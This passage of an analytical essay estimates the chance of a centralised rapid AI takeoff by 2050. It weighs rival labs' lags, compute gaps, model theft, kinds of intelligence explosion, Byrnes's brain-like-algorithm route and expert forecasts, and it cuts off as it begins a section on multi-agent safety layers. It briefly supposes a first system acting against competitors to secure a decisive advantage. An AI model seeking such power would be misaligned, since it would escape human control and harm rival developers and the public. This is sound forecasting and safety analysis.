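The last factor, P(C given A and F), is the chance that no rival has comparable systems when a rapid takeoff ends. What counts as comparable is a matter of judgement, but past models give some sense of scale. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) equates a thousandfold increase in effective compute, or about three years of progress, with one jump the size of that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A rival one year behind is a third of such a jump away, or about as far as Claude 3.7 Sonnet is from Opus 4.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

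A one-year lead is a borderline case. Chinese models have at times trailed American ones by slightly more than that, and people still spoke of a race. With a two-year lead and a hundredfold difference in effective compute, most people would probably agree that the leader is alone in front.

### How close the rivals are now

Among released models, the leading laboratories are almost level. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared the top of the Epoch index in October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Google had not been so close to the front since February, so the gaps between the top three can widen and narrow over several months.

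Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a few months further back. Epoch AI once put their average lag at three months, and later found an average of four months since January 2026. On 3 December the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the top open model there, GLM-5.3, matches the scores closed models had six to seven months earlier.

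American developers have built every model at the frontier of the index since 2023. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. The technology writer Dan Wang puts the gap at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, mentions a gap of up to nine months and cites export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

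The difference in computing power is much larger. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has about nine times as much as China, and Wang estimates about seven times. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. The ratio between the two sites, about 14 to 1, is larger than either estimate for the two countries, which suggests that China's chips are more spread out as well as fewer.

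### Why progress might stay shared

The AI companies of 2026 share less with each other than Robin Hanson expected, but ideas still spread between them. Researchers who change employers remember which experiments worked. Wang notes that many researchers from China have moved to American laboratories, which offer higher pay and more computing power. Rivals can also learn from a released model by distilling it, and just knowing that something is possible saves them some of the work of finding out how to do it.

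Developers also share hardware suppliers. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Chinese developers will probably keep preferring Western chips when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and badly documented. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American chips and cloud services also help Chinese models reach customers. A shared supplier makes it harder for one developer to win through better chips, but some developers can still have more chips than others.

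The most developed argument for a shared takeoff is about the economics of specialisation. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from many AI services working together, each limited to its own task, than from one all-purpose agent. He called this model Comprehensive AI Services. One objection is that customers want agents that can complete whole projects, and the leading models of 2026 are general-purpose agents.

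*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the idea that allows for such agents. Its patchwork AGI hypothesis is that general ability first arises from a network of limited agents, none of which has it alone. To write a financial report, for example, one agent might ask a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse trends, and then combine their results. Shared communication protocols let agents find each other and pass on work.

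Tomašev and colleagues argue that a frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Even if frontier models became much cheaper, specialised ones might still cost slightly less. Demand therefore supports a large variety of agents, and much of the progress comes from better ways of directing each task to the right one. On this view, AGI is a "state of affairs" in a decentralised economy of agents.

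The market in 2026 supports part of this. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. Fireworks, which runs models for others, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's developer service had handled in March.

This is good evidence about which models customers will buy, but weaker evidence about who will be ahead in research. A law firm may be content with a model that is six months old. A laboratory competing to lead in research will use its best model wherever the extra ability speeds up the work, and it can build its own cheap specialised models for the rest. Cheap competitors affect the race mainly through money, because the leading developers can buy fewer chips if competition lowers their profits.

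*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues more broadly that the idea of a single mind raising itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong, because intelligence has always grown through social organisation. Primate intelligence scaled with group size, language let people build on knowledge they had not discovered themselves, and writing and bureaucracy extended this. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the whole system did for the economy.

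They find the same pattern inside AI models. When developers reward a model only for correct answers, its reasoning begins to resemble a conversation between different perspectives that question and check each other. Strengthening this conversational reasoning improves accuracy on hard problems. Séb Krier, a co-author of *Distributional AGI Safety*, similarly criticises the "single genius model" of progress, arguing that most innovations come from cooperation and competition, and that no model has unlimited computation or memory for context.

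A centralised takeoff doesn't need a lone machine that thinks of everything, so strong arguments against such a machine don't rule it out. The finding about reasoning models shows that a productive "society" can fit inside a single model, which one company can own. Earlier social explosions spread across many groups partly because nobody could make a million copies of a trained scribe and keep them all in one place.

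### Many copies under one owner

A company running a million copies of its best model has a system that looks distributed. The copies can divide up a problem, approach it from different directions and criticise each other's results. Evans and colleagues describe agents that split into new copies, assign them subtasks and combine their output. Tomašev and colleagues add that agents in a collective may all be copies of one base model, which would reduce misalignment within the group.

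A takeoff driven by these copies would still be centralised, because one developer has them all and can pause, retrain or redirect them. It would also fit the patchwork hypothesis if the copies had general ability only when working together. The hypothesis therefore counts against C only if the patches belong to different owners.

The reverse mistake is to count thousands of firms as independent participants in a market when they all rent their agents from the same developer. The developer can withdraw the model from all of them, and may have a much better one that it doesn't rent out. With open weights, different owners do have independent control, though all their copies may share the same flaws.

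### How speed enlarges a lead

Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, six months later. While both advance at the same steady rate, the rival is six months of progress behind. Then the leader automates its research and moves ten times as fast. By the time the rival reaches the point where the leader sped up, six months later, the leader has made as much progress as would have taken five years at the earlier rate. The gap has grown to five years of progress, although the rival is still six months behind on the calendar.

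In general, once the fast phase has lasted longer than the rival's lag,

gap in years of progress = lag in years × pace

where the pace is 1 at the earlier rate. The gap stays at this size for as long as the pace does. When the leader runs out of easy improvements and slows down, the rival catches up within six months, unless the leader has used that time to prevent it. The definition of a centralised takeoff concerns the end of the fast phase, when the gap is at its widest.

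Davidson and Houlden's range of initial speed-ups shows how much this matters. The table shows how often a rival ends up at least one or two years of progress behind if the pace stays constant for one year. It covers the part of their range that is fast enough for a rapid takeoff, which without new chips is 3 to 16 times the earlier pace of AI progress.

| Rival's lag when the fast phase begins | At least one year behind | At least two years behind |
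|---|---|---|
| One month | 17% | 0% |
| Two months | 59% | 17% |
| Three months | 83% | 41% |
| Six months | 100% | 83% |

At the earlier pace, all of these rivals would be less than a year behind. Speed and centralisation are therefore strongly correlated, and the fastest takeoffs are the most likely to leave one developer alone in front.

The calculation assumes that the lag in months stays the same when progress speeds up. Followers might shorten it, since their own AI researchers would be improving too and could study whatever the leader released. In a weak test of this, the average lag of open-weight models did not shrink as the frontier began to move faster, and Epoch AI's estimates rose slightly, from three months to four. But open-weight developers could study released models throughout, which may not be possible during a fast phase.

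### Secrecy, unequal compute and mergers

All the published lags compare models that the public can use. METR's assessment of Anthropic included internal models ahead of the released ones, and rivals presumably have some too, so the true gaps could be larger or smaller than the published ones. Holding models back also slows imitation. If the leader releases each model three months after finishing it, a rival that depends on distillation will be at least three months behind. If progress is ten times faster than before, that delay equals two and a half years of progress at the earlier pace.

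A developer that stops releasing models gives up revenue it would normally need to buy more chips. But if better software alone can drive a year of rapid progress, the chips it already has may be enough. Developers also withhold models for other reasons. Parrack notes that OpenAI cancelled a release in September 2026 over safety concerns, and that failed training runs and forced pauses had also set the company back by weeks or months. If progress were ten times faster than before, a developer that paused for two months would lose about twenty months of progress at the earlier pace. In a close race, that could leave one developer alone in front or give the lead to a different one.

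A developer with more compute can pull ahead of a rival that starts level with it. Parrack estimates that, given equally capable AI, having about 3.5 times a rival's compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, because research doesn't divide perfectly among more workers. This is close to a square root relationship, so twice the compute would make research about 1.4 times as fast. If the developer with twice the compute made ten years of progress in one year, its rival would make about seven and end up about three years of progress behind. In a takeoff that only just counted as rapid, the gap would be about 0.9 years of progress.

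Differences of this size already exist among the leading companies. AI Futures' *Why America Wins* (2025) estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5% to 10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. Google did not use all of its compute for AI, so these figures overstate how unequal the research budgets were.

A government could change these proportions quickly by merging projects. AI Futures emphasises that the compute in a single project is what matters, and that China could catch up or even lead if it concentrated its chips better than the United States did. The effect on C depends on which country merges its projects. If China alone pooled its chips, it might have a project roughly as well equipped as one leading American company. Adding this strong rival would make a solitary lead less likely.

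If the United States alone merged its developers, it would remove the leader's closest rivals. If China also merged its developers and the American project had nine times as much compute, the American project would do research about three times as fast, by the same rule. Even if both projects started with equal models and the takeoff barely counted as rapid, China's would be two years of progress behind after twelve months. If the American project made ten years of progress in that time, the gap would be nearly seven years. A merger in the United States is therefore the most reliable route to a centralised takeoff, at least if nobody steals the results.

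### Theft and shortages of chips

A rival that steals the leader's trained model closes the capability gap at once. Parrack argues that the American lead is an illusion if China can take most of it overnight by distilling models, stealing them or copying algorithmic secrets, and that frontier laboratories are not on track to protect themselves against a state.

A single theft wouldn't keep a rival with less compute level with the leader, though. Suppose a developer with 3.5 times less compute steals the leader's model at the start of the fast phase. Both then use the same AI researchers, but the leader makes ten years of progress per year and the thief makes about 5.3. The thief is 2.4 years of progress behind after six months and 4.7 after a year. If the leader instead made three years of progress per year, the thief would be 1.4 years behind after a year. To stay comparable, a rival with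 less compute would have to keep stealing, or steal near the end of the fast phase. A rival with as many chips as the leader could stay level after a single theft.

Smaller leaks work the same way. If every important idea reaches the rival within a month, the rival can't stay much further behind than a month plus the time it takes to put an idea to use. Hanson's case therefore depends on leaks speeding up along with research. People change jobs every few years, which is too slow to keep rivals level during a takeoff that lasts one year. Espionage and the copying of released models could be fast enough.

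A shortage of chips makes a developer's lead depend more on having the most hardware than on having the best algorithms first. If extra thinking achieves little without more compute for experiments, the leader's better AI researchers don't help it much, and a rival with the same number of chips can keep nearly the same pace. A developer with far fewer chips still falls behind.

Anyone who controls the supply of chips could decide who stays in the race. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) forecasts that Huawei will produce about 25 times less total compute than Nvidia, with export controls limiting its main ways of growing. Anthropic describes a scenario for 2028 in which China catches up or pulls ahead "on the back of American compute". Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from tighter controls, but it is plausible that American chips could help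 China catch up. Export controls make it harder for foreign rivals to keep up, while selling chips abroad reduces the chance that the US would lead alone.

### Three kinds of intelligence explosion

How much a takeoff concentrates power also depends on what AI has to improve. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intelligence explosion. The first needs only better software. An "AI-technology" explosion also needs better chips, which AI helps to design, and a "full-stack" explosion needs AI and robots to build more chip factories as well.

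| Explosion | Main delay in the loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Who has control or influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | Owners of existing chips and algorithms |
| AI-technology | Many months to produce new chips | 75% | Also companies that design and make chips |
| Full-stack | Years to build new factories | 90% | Also mining, construction and energy industries |

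The percentages are rough and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. They increase down the table because each explosion includes the feedback loops of the ones above it.

A software explosion concentrates power most because its leader can do all the work on chips it already has. Suppliers therefore can't demand a share of the control or sell the improvements to a competitor. Outsiders may not even see it happening. Davidson and colleagues think a large enough software explosion could leave power with one country or even one company.

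An AI-technology explosion would depend on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as well as the United States. Those companies could refuse to supply the leader, or could also supply its rivals. A full-stack explosion would involve whole industrial economies, probably including China and the Gulf states, which can build quickly. It would also start slowly, so a rival six months behind would have time to respond before the pace became extreme.

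The kind of explosion most likely to accelerate is therefore the least likely to leave one developer alone. But this doesn't lower P(C given A and F) much, because the two kinds other than a software explosion are at first too slow to satisfy F. Davidson and colleagues estimate that making as many AI chips as already exist would take about twelve months. A takeoff that satisfies F soon after AI takes over the research will nearly always be a software explosion, so learning that a takeoff is rapid makes the most concentrated kind more likely. The other two kinds could satisfy F later, once AI had shortened the delays in making chips.

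A software explosion might also be short. In one of their scenarios, called "bumpy", software improves about a thousandfold, just enough for a rapid takeoff, and then slows. Slower explosions in chips follow later. A rival three months behind the leader would be nine months of progress behind at the end of the fast phase, but would reach the same plateau only three months after the leader, so it is hard to call the leader alone.

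### A range for P(C given A and F)

The most important unknown is the closest rival's lag when the fast phase begins. Public scores suggest a month or less, but hidden models, setbacks and unequal compute could easily make it two or three months. If one, two and three months are equally likely, the table of lags gives about a 20% chance of a gap of at least two years and a little over a 50% chance of at least one year.

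Those figures assume that the rivals have similar compute and learn nothing from the leader beyond what keeps them on the same path. A merger of American projects would raise the probability a good deal. Theft, fast copying and continued model releases would lower it, and companies that need revenue have a strong reason to keep releasing models. A reasonable range for P(C given A and F) is therefore about 15% to 50%. Much of the width comes from the question of how large a gap makes a rival's systems incomparable.

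To go below 10% on the constant-pace calculation, someone would have to expect the closest rival to stay within about eight weeks of the leader, or four weeks if a one-year gap is already too large. The leading laboratories may well be that close today, but nobody outside them can check, because the relevant comparison is between their best internal models.

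## Turning the evidence into a degree of confidence

Suppose there is a 70% chance that AI comes to do nearly all AI research by 2050. Suppose that rapid progress then has a 60% chance, close to the result of Davidson and Houlden's simulation, and that one developer then has a 20% chance of being alone in front. The probability of a centralised rapid takeoff that starts by 2050 is

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.084

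or 8.4%. All three inputs are illustrative, and reasonable people could change any of them.

The 70% needs some support. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a group of AI experts and successful forecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave artificial general intelligence an 80% chance of existing before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance of existing by 2050, which makes about 40% by 2050. But the definition was demanding, requiring the AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

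AI research is only one occupation, and AI companies are trying hard to automate it. According to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems were completing 26% of its research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates Anthropic's data to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. That date is probably too early, because the last part of a job is often the hardest to automate, but 70% by 2050 doesn't seem unreasonably high.

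The table combines the ranges that the evidence supports for the other two factors with a range of 40% to 90% for the first.

| | AI does nearly all AI research by 2050 | Progress is then rapid | One developer is then alone in front | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of every range | 40% | 33% | 15% | 2% |
| Illustration | 70% | 60% | 20% | 8.4% |
| High end of every range | 90% | 67% | 50% | 30% |

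Multiplying the low ends of all the ranges still gives a total above 1%. With the first two factors fixed at 70% and 60%, the third must be below about 24% for the total to fall below 10%, below about 2.4% for it to fall below 1%, and below about 0.24% for it to fall below 0.1%.

It is hard to be confident enough of a close race to justify 2.4%. If a solitary lead means being at least two years of progress ahead, a rival three months behind when the fast phase begins ends up two or more years behind about 41% of the time. A 6% chance of a three-month lag therefore gives about a 2.4% chance of a solitary lead, even if the rival is otherwise certain to keep up. Nobody outside the leading laboratories can currently be 94% confident that the laboratories' best internal models are less than three months apart.

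### The chance that the model is wrong

The 8.4% assumes that the reasoning behind the formula and its inputs is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to allow for the chance that it isn't. If T is the takeoff and S means that the argument is sound, then

P(T) = P(T given S) × P(S) + P(T given not S) × P(not S)

Someone who trusts the model 80%, and would otherwise put the probability at 20%, gets

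0.8 × 8.4% + 0.2 × 20% = 6.7% + 4.0% = 10.7%

Ord and colleagues suggest estimating P(S) by asking whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. For a takeoff, the theory includes the growth equation that Jones devised for human economies, which may fail when the research workforce grows a thousandfold. The model could fail by leaving out an important route to a takeoff. If the theory has a 95% chance of being adequate, the model has an 85% chance of being adequate, and the calculations have a 99% chance of being correct, then P(S) is 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.99, or about 80%.

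The adjustment is small here because 8.4% and 20% are not very far apart. It matters much more for very low probabilities. Ord and colleagues imagine a report in which experts estimate the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

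The total probability is at least P(T given not S) × P(not S), however low the model's estimate is. So a sceptic defending a very low probability needs an argument that is correspondingly unlikely to be wrong. The table shows the highest chance of a flaw the argument can have while still supporting the sceptic's probability, assuming that the argument, if sound, makes a centralised rapid takeoff impossible.

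| Probability if the argument is flawed | To stay below 10% | To stay below 1% | To stay below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | any | 20% | 2% |
| 10% | any | 10% | 1% |
| 20% | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |

A flaw rate of 1% or less is a high standard, even in fields with good data. Ord and colleagues cite studies that found the wrong dose in 1% to 2% of hospital drug administrations, errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, and error rates of around 88% in audits of spreadsheets. These are all mistakes in calculation. Arguments about takeoff can also be wrong because they depend on theories that nobody has tested under the relevant conditions.

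*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses a more extreme case, in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10^−40. The physics may well imply a number that small, but no human argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence.

Uncertainty about a model could lower a probability as well as raise it. Ord and colleagues agree, but they point out that when the model's answer is extremely low, almost any alternative is higher. An answer of 8.4% is high enough that the alternative could be lower. If someone thinks the chance of a centralised rapid takeoff is only 2% if the model is flawed, the total falls to 7.1%. The adjustment is therefore a strong reason to reject an estimate of 0.01%, but only a weak reason to raise one from 8% to 11%.

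Independent arguments can reduce the chance of error. If a sceptic has two arguments, each sufficient by itself and each with a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both fail is only 1%, provided the flaws are independent. An argument from scarce computing power and an argument from Naam's estimate of a weak feedback loop could easily fail together, because both rely on the premise that thinking is only a modest part of research effort. A bottleneck argument and an argument that stolen models would keep rivals level are less likely to share a flaw.

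### Byrnes's argument for a different kind of AI

*Foom & Doom 1*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, makes the most detailed case that the formula omits an important route. Byrnes doesn't expect large language models ever to become superintelligent. He expects someone to discover a very different learning algorithm, similar to the human brain's, and to turn it into superintelligence with very little further research. Takeoff would then be sharp and local even if AI did none of the research.

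Byrnes describes the human cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that begins with random settings. Its design has to fit into a small genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people invented farming, science and rockets without any change to that design. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found yet, and that huge amounts of computing power and research make up for its absence in language models.

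Byrnes then argues that most of the work comes before anyone notices the new algorithm. Language models become useful early because they imitate human text. A brain-like system would have to build its understanding from scratch, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human player takes a lot of work, but going far beyond that level then takes very little. He therefore guesses that only 0 to 30 person-years of research separate the first clearly relevant system from superintelligence, compared with millions in the scenario *AI 2027*. He expects this step to take zero to two calendar years.

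Byrnes also expects training to need only the equivalent of about one gaming graphics card, and perhaps a couple of weeks. If so, the chip shortage that might slow today's laboratories would hardly matter, and tens of thousands of groups could train such a system once they knew how. The takeoff would therefore be centralised only if the first group kept its secret, or if its system acted against competitors before they caught up. Byrnes thinks a decisive strategic advantage would be hard to avoid.

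Byrnes answers the objection that somebody would already have found such an algorithm by comparing it to the Riemann hypothesis, which had remained unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. The comparison supports the point that a valuable discovery can take a long time. But Byrnes also expects language models to remain ordinary research tools, like a programming library, and the doubling of Anthropic's pace counts against that. If today's kind of AI can automate research, it will probably do so before anyone builds a brain-like system by hand, and it may then find the brain-like algorithm. Byrnes's sharp takeoff would then come after AI had taken over the research, a case the formula already covers.

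The estimate of 0 to 30 person-years is the weakest step in the argument. Byrnes bases it partly on not seeing what could slow progress between the first impressive system and superintelligence, but people often don't see an obstacle until they reach it. AlphaZero also had a perfect simulator of its world, which an AI learning to run a company would not have. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could be very profitable, and says that more than 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance expect language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence.

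Still, dismissing Byrnes completely requires a lot of confidence about algorithms that nobody has seen. Suppose a system built on such algorithms has a 5% chance of arriving by 2050 and before AI has automated research, and the first group to build it then has a 40% chance of remaining the sole leader. This route would add 2 percentage points to the probability of a centralised rapid takeoff. If the 40% is right, a sceptic who wants to keep the total below 1% must put the chance of the system arriving this way below 2.5%, even if every other route is impossible.

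### The record of recent forecasts

Forecasters have recently underestimated AI more often than they have overestimated it. In *My picture of the present in AI* (April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that AI tools were making engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast. He estimated that they sped up overall AI progress by only 1.15 to 1.2 times, because engineering is one part of research labour, labour is one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

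METR's central estimates imply that AI alone had raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times its old level by October. If AI caused only half the speedup, the figure is 1.45, still above Greenblatt's range. It falls to about 1.3 with METR's lower estimate, which covers all developers. So the forecast was probably too low, but the evidence doesn't prove it. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

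Greenblatt's method was sensible, and Cotra used almost the same reasoning in reverse to infer that researchers must be about ten times as fast. The two disagree mainly about how much AI was helping researchers. Outsiders have to guess at this, and insiders measure it badly.

Panels of experts have made similar errors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes a LEAP round from November and December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. However, a commenter noted that the sample contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and that earlier models had together solved three.

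In the April and May 2026 survey round, LEAP experts predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

These misses are a reason to widen the estimates for automation and rapid progress, mostly upwards. They don't show whether one developer would be alone, because several companies can make fast benchmark gains at once. They also don't show that people who expect an early takeoff have better judgement. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) reports a survey, open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, in which 421 people predicted AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that respondents who expected human-level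 AI by 2030 did slightly worse than those who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### How far experts disagree

The closest thing to a direct survey on rapid takeoff is a pilot that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding general forecasting records. The organisers asked for the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow at least as much as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster said 8%.

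The tripled pace in the question matches the definition of a rapid takeoff, but it must last two years instead of one and is measured against an older, probably slower period. The question also doesn't cover who is ahead. With the illustrative 20% chance that one developer is alone, the answers imply a 4% and a 1.6% chance of a centralised rapid takeoff before 2029.

The participants also made conditional forecasts. If AI came to outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. The experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, though some superforecasters were much more sceptical. That condition is close to AI doing nearly all AI research, so the experts' answer fits a P(F given A) between one third and two thirds. METR warns that some medians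 are fragile because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions.

Interviews show more clearly why experts disagree. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The interviewers told participants that an intelligence explosion meant AI developing better AI, faster each time, until the process sustained itself without people. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea of AI recursively improving itself, but 16 of the transcripts contained doubts about explosive growth. Eleven participants mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

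Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers see unreleased systems but also have commercial reasons to believe in fast progress. Academics told the interviewers that talk of an intelligence explosion could damage a career. Each group therefore has reasons to favour its own view.

The sample probably overstates interest in the subject. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some because they had published on recursive self-improvement, and found others through professional contacts and recommendations. In the interviews' one finding about centralisation, half of the 20 participants who gave a clear view on deployment expected companies to keep models that can do AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release.

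*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published on 28 September 2026, is the most prominent statement of concern. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic. The paper warns that automated research could compress years of progress into months or less and turn modest leads into decisive ones. It calls for governments to monitor the automation of AI research and to have ways of slowing it.

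Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that the authors call an explosion far from certain and list computing constraints, diminishing returns and slow training runs among the things that could prevent it. According to Dong Jing (2026), in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, they calculate that progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so that a year's progress would take five weeks. This calculation assumes full automation and a returns parameter r that stays near its historical estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, although r would probably be lower if the supply of chips were fixed.

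The warning is good evidence that some well-informed people take the possibility of a rapid takeoff seriously, including some who can see what is happening inside the companies. It doesn't show how common that view is, because people who thought the risk negligible would not have signed it.

How much a minority of worried experts should count depends on why they disagree with the others. Suppose someone gives 90% weight to sceptics, who put the probability of a centralised rapid takeoff at 0.1%, and 10% weight to believers, who put it at 30%. The ordinary average is 3.1%. A geometric average, which multiplies the estimates, gives about 0.2%. The ordinary average is right if the two groups hold rival theories of how AI research works and one theory is true, because the calculation is then the same as the one for model error. The geometric average makes more sense if everyone has the same evidence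 and theory and differs only in judgement. The disagreement about takeoff looks more like a disagreement between theories. If so, a sceptic who wants an overall estimate below 1% can give the believers only about 3% weight.

### The case for more confidence

A centralised rapid takeoff requires several things to be true together, and people tend to overestimate the probability of such combinations because a detailed story feels plausible. Each further requirement lowers the probability. The estimates of rapid progress mostly assume that companies keep going as fast as they can, but a government might order a pause, a war might cut off the supply of chips, or a company might stop after a frightening incident. If there is a 25% chance that such an event prevents a takeoff that would otherwise happen, the illustrative 8.4% falls to 6.3%.

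Predictions of local takeoff, especially Yudkowsky's, have also done badly. This is a reason to distrust confident stories, including Byrnes's, in which one project leaves everyone else behind. It is weaker evidence against a takeoff inside a large company that already owns data centres.

The sceptics are also right that "we can't rule it out" justifies very little. Nobody can rule out an asteroid impact next year, or many stranger disasters, and nobody could prepare for them all. If tiny probabilities always matter, anyone can demand any precaution by describing a terrible enough outcome. Philosophers call this extreme form of the problem Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are very far from tiny. But that reply covers AI disasters of every kind, and a centralised rapid takeoff is a narrower event. Anyone who wants resources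 to prepare for one therefore has to state its probability and compare it with other risks.

A reasonable probability for a centralised rapid takeoff by 2050 is between 3% and 20%. With the chance of automation held at 70%, the ranges for the other two factors give about 3.5% to 23%. Allowing for a deliberate or accidental halt lowers both ends by a quarter, and Byrnes's route adds perhaps one point to the lower end and three to the upper. Someone can therefore defend a figure below 10%, but a figure below 1% requires near certainty about something currently uncertain, such as how close the leading laboratories' internal models are.

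### Common errors

Most bad estimates of this probability go wrong in a few recognisable ways.

- Multiplying correlated steps as if they were independent. Suppose two theories are equally likely. On one, computing power hardly limits research, so rapid progress has a 90% chance and a solitary leader a 35% chance. On the other, the figures are 30% and 5%. The averages are 60% and 20%, which give 8.4% after multiplying by 70%. The correct answer is about 11.5%, because rapid progress would itself be evidence for the first theory. A typical sign of this error is an estimate of the leader's advantage that comes from today's market and stays the same however fast progress becomes.

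- Splitting the event into many steps until the product is tiny. Eight steps at 70% each give less than 6%. The result is meaningful only if each figure assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. Suspect this error when every step gets a similar, moderate-sounding probability and nobody has added up the alternative routes.

- Refuting the extreme version. The words "overnight", "basement" and "godlike" usually give this away. An argument that nobody can build a superintelligence in a week says little about three years of progress in one.

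- Counting the same doubt twice. Someone lowers the chance of rapid progress because computing power is scarce, although the researchers' estimates already allow for that. Byrnes's route invites the same error in the other direction: a person who adds it separately shouldn't also use it to raise the probability for the case in which the model is wrong.

- Quoting a conditional forecast as a prediction. The five-week figure in the September warning describes what might follow full automation. Newspaper headlines tend to drop the "if".

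- Misreading a survey question. The LEAP question about artificial general intelligence asked how likely it was that most panellists would agree that it existed, which is partly a forecast of other people's opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its report on an earlier LEAP round, as discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records, because of an error over a question with this kind of framing.

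- Treating a threshold as a cliff. The illustration gives 8.4% before the allowance for model error and 10.7% after it. Anyone whose plans change completely between those two numbers is relying on precision that none of the inputs has.

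## What distributed approaches to AI safety assume about takeoff

If a centralised rapid takeoff has a 3% to 20% probability, there is an 80% to 97% probability that it won't happen. In many futures without one, capable AI systems with different owners will deal with each other constantly. Multi-agent safety is the study of the risks this creates and of ways to make AI systems keep each other in check. Only some of this work would stay relevant if one developer pulled far ahead, depending mostly on who has to enforce each safety measure. A developer can apply some measures to its own agents, but others need a rival, an insurer or a regulator strong enough to make it comply.

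### Four layers of protection for an agent economy

Tomašev and colleagues think that general ability may arise first from a network of limited agents, and they propose to protect that network with four layers of defence. They don't expect any single layer to be enough, so the framework is robust only if the layers mostly fail for different reasons.

| Layer | Examples | Value if one developer is far ahead |
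|---|---|---|
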